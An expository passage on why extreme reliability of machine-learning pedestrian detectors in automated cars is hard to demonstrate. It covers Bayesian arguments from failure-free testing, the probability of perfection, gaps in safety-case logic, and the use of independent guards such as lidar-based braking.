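The difficulty of justifying a strong prior is much older than automated driving. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that has run for t hours without a failure. If the observer had no prior belief about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

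t / (t + s).

After t hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is therefore one half. After 3.0 million event-free hours, the engineers of the example car should expect an even chance of another 3.0 million. To have an even chance that an aircraft's flight software will run for 10⁹ hours without failure, engineers would first have to observe it for 10⁹ hours without failure, which would take more than 100,000 years with a single system.

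Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that could fill the gap, such as a developer's good record with earlier products. If all n earlier products met their target and the observer started with no opinion about the development process, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a 90 percent belief, the example car's developer would need eight earlier detectors from the same process, all known to produce fewer than one run per ten million hours. Showing this by testing would take 30 million event-free hours for just one of them.

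Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement. They concluded that no method existed for validating extreme reliability in complex software.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli published "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software." Bishop and colleagues cite both papers to support the view that some industries require levels of reliability that nobody will ever be able to claim convincingly with high confidence.

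These arguments do not rule out the example claim, because one run per million hours is a thousand times less strict than the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a large fleet can drive the necessary hours. The arguments do apply to the collision rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour behind the claim, which would take 300 million collision-free hours to show directly.

### The probability of perfection

For simple software, a strong prior can also come from an expert's belief that the program has some chance of containing no faults. Its developers may have avoided all faults if the program does little, has a simple design and comes with a formal proof.

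Bishop and colleagues show how much a belief that the system may be perfect can lower its worst-case expected failure probability. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. After 1,000 successful demands, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.0005, the same as the expert's original bound. If the expert also starts out 90 percent sure that the system is perfect, it falls to 0.00003. With enough successful demands it can then get arbitrarily close to zero, because each success makes perfection more probable.

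Bensalem and colleagues consider this idea unsuitable for machine learning because neural network failures are too easy to find. A single known failure rules out perfection, and developers know of many images that their detector gets wrong. The network also has no complete specification to satisfy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) draws the same distinction between simple protection software, which may be free of faults, and vehicle software that relies on machine learning.

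The engineers of the example car could make the weaker claim that the detector sometimes misses individual frames but never misses the same pedestrian ten frames in a row. But they have no specification from which to prove this, and a single run of ten misses during development would refute it for that version of the detector. If retraining fixed the cause, they would still have little reason to think that no other causes remained.

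### A missing premise

Even if the engineers can justify both the bound and a strong belief in it, the argument that connects the bound to safety may have a gap. Cheng and colleagues found such a gap when they used a theorem prover to check their argument for enlarging a detector's boxes. They wanted to show that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian anywhere in the operational design domain. They started with two premises:

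1. The training data represent the domain so well that whatever holds for the network's output on the training images also holds in use.
2. On every training image, the enlarged box covers the labelled box.

The argument's conclusion does not follow, although the argument looks complete and its first premise is far stronger than any real dataset could justify. It fails because the second premise is about the labelled box and the conclusion is about the person. The proof worked only after it included the premise that every label covers the real pedestrian and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

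The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. It doesn't show that the labels are good, so somebody still has to check them against something else. It also doesn't make the first premise more realistic.

Cheng and colleagues use the example to criticise a common way of quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Some researchers use Dempster-Shafer theory to calculate confidence in a conclusion from confidence in the supporting claims. This method of combining evidence lets an assessor leave part of the belief uncommitted, as "don't know". An assessor who is 100 percent sure of the two original premises might combine them and report 100 percent confidence in the conclusion, even though it does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that the calculated confidence is only an upper bound until someone has checked the logic.

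Confidence also falls quickly when a valid argument has many premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI models for cyberattacks. This part has seven components, all of which must be true. Reaching 95 percent confidence overall requires 99.3 percent confidence in each component, whether the calculation multiplies the probabilities or adds up the doubts.

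The safety argument for the example car has at least five premises:

- The detector's event rate is below the limit.
- The checks found every run during the test.
- The test represents future driving.
- The software on sale is the version that the engineers tested.
- No more than one run in a hundred ends in a collision.

If the engineers are 95 percent sure of each of the five premises, they can be at least 75 percent sure of all five, or about 77 percent sure if the doubts are independent. Driving more event-free hours would strengthen only the first premise. Once the engineers have passed the test, they may gain more by checking the labels or measuring how many runs end in a collision.

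### Assuring the network or guarding it

Some researchers conclude that the safety argument should depend on the network as little as possible. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention has moved from the safe use of AI to "safe AI", and they want to reverse this. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they describe the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned perception system's model of the surroundings. They therefore turn to guards (separate systems that check or override the main one) and defence in depth (several layers of protection).

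The best argument for a guard is that its task is much easier than driving. It only has to decide whether the next manoeuvre is safe, so engineers can write down what it should do, keep it small and verify it. It makes sense to assign a probability of perfection to such a program. With a guard in place, the network can fail much more often. If the example detector produced one run per 1,000 hours and the guard failed to prevent harm in one in 1,000 of those runs, there would be one unhandled run per million hours. The engineers could confirm the detector's rate in 3,000 event-free hours.

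That saving depends on verifying the guard by more than testing. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the guard handles all but one in 1,000 runs, the engineers would need to see it handle 3,000 runs without a failure. At one run per 1,000 hours, this would take 3 million hours, the same as testing the detector for the original claim.

Those who want evidence about the network itself can reply that developers use a network because nobody knows how to write a program for the task. Bensalem and colleagues give this as a main reason for using machine learning. A guard that is simple enough to verify may be unable to tell a child from a windblown cardboard box. It must then brake for both, which could cause a rear-end collision, or for neither. Its designers must also have foreseen the danger it is meant to prevent, whereas a count of failures on the road includes those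 that nobody imagined. However, Bensalem and colleagues propose to analyse the whole system as well as the network, and to carry statistical guarantees from one level to the other.

How much a guard can contribute depends on the information it receives. The safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad describe relies on the vehicle's speed, the planned path and the tracks of nearby objects. If those tracks come from the example detector, they omit any pedestrian the detector has never found. The monitor could then apply its rules perfectly and still let the car drive on. An engineer who verified only the rules would make the same kind of mistake as Cheng and colleagues, by proving something about the list of objects instead of about the people on the road.

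An emergency brake, which seems a natural guard, often has the same weakness. Rueß and Burton's running example is an emergency brake that senses its surroundings through machine learning. SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake, will not brake for a person whom its camera's neural network misses, even if its radar has detected them.

Other guards don't need learned recognition. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* mentions a monitor that compares distances measured by lidar and by a stereo camera. A guard for the example car could brake whenever the lidar measures something solid in the car's path, without classifying it. This guard could catch a run of ten misses because it doesn't use the camera detector's output.

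Engineers could verify the program that turns those distances into a braking command. But they would need measurements on the road to show that enough laser light returns from a person in a dark coat on a wet night, and that the guard will not brake for spray from a lorry, because both depend on the sensor and the weather.
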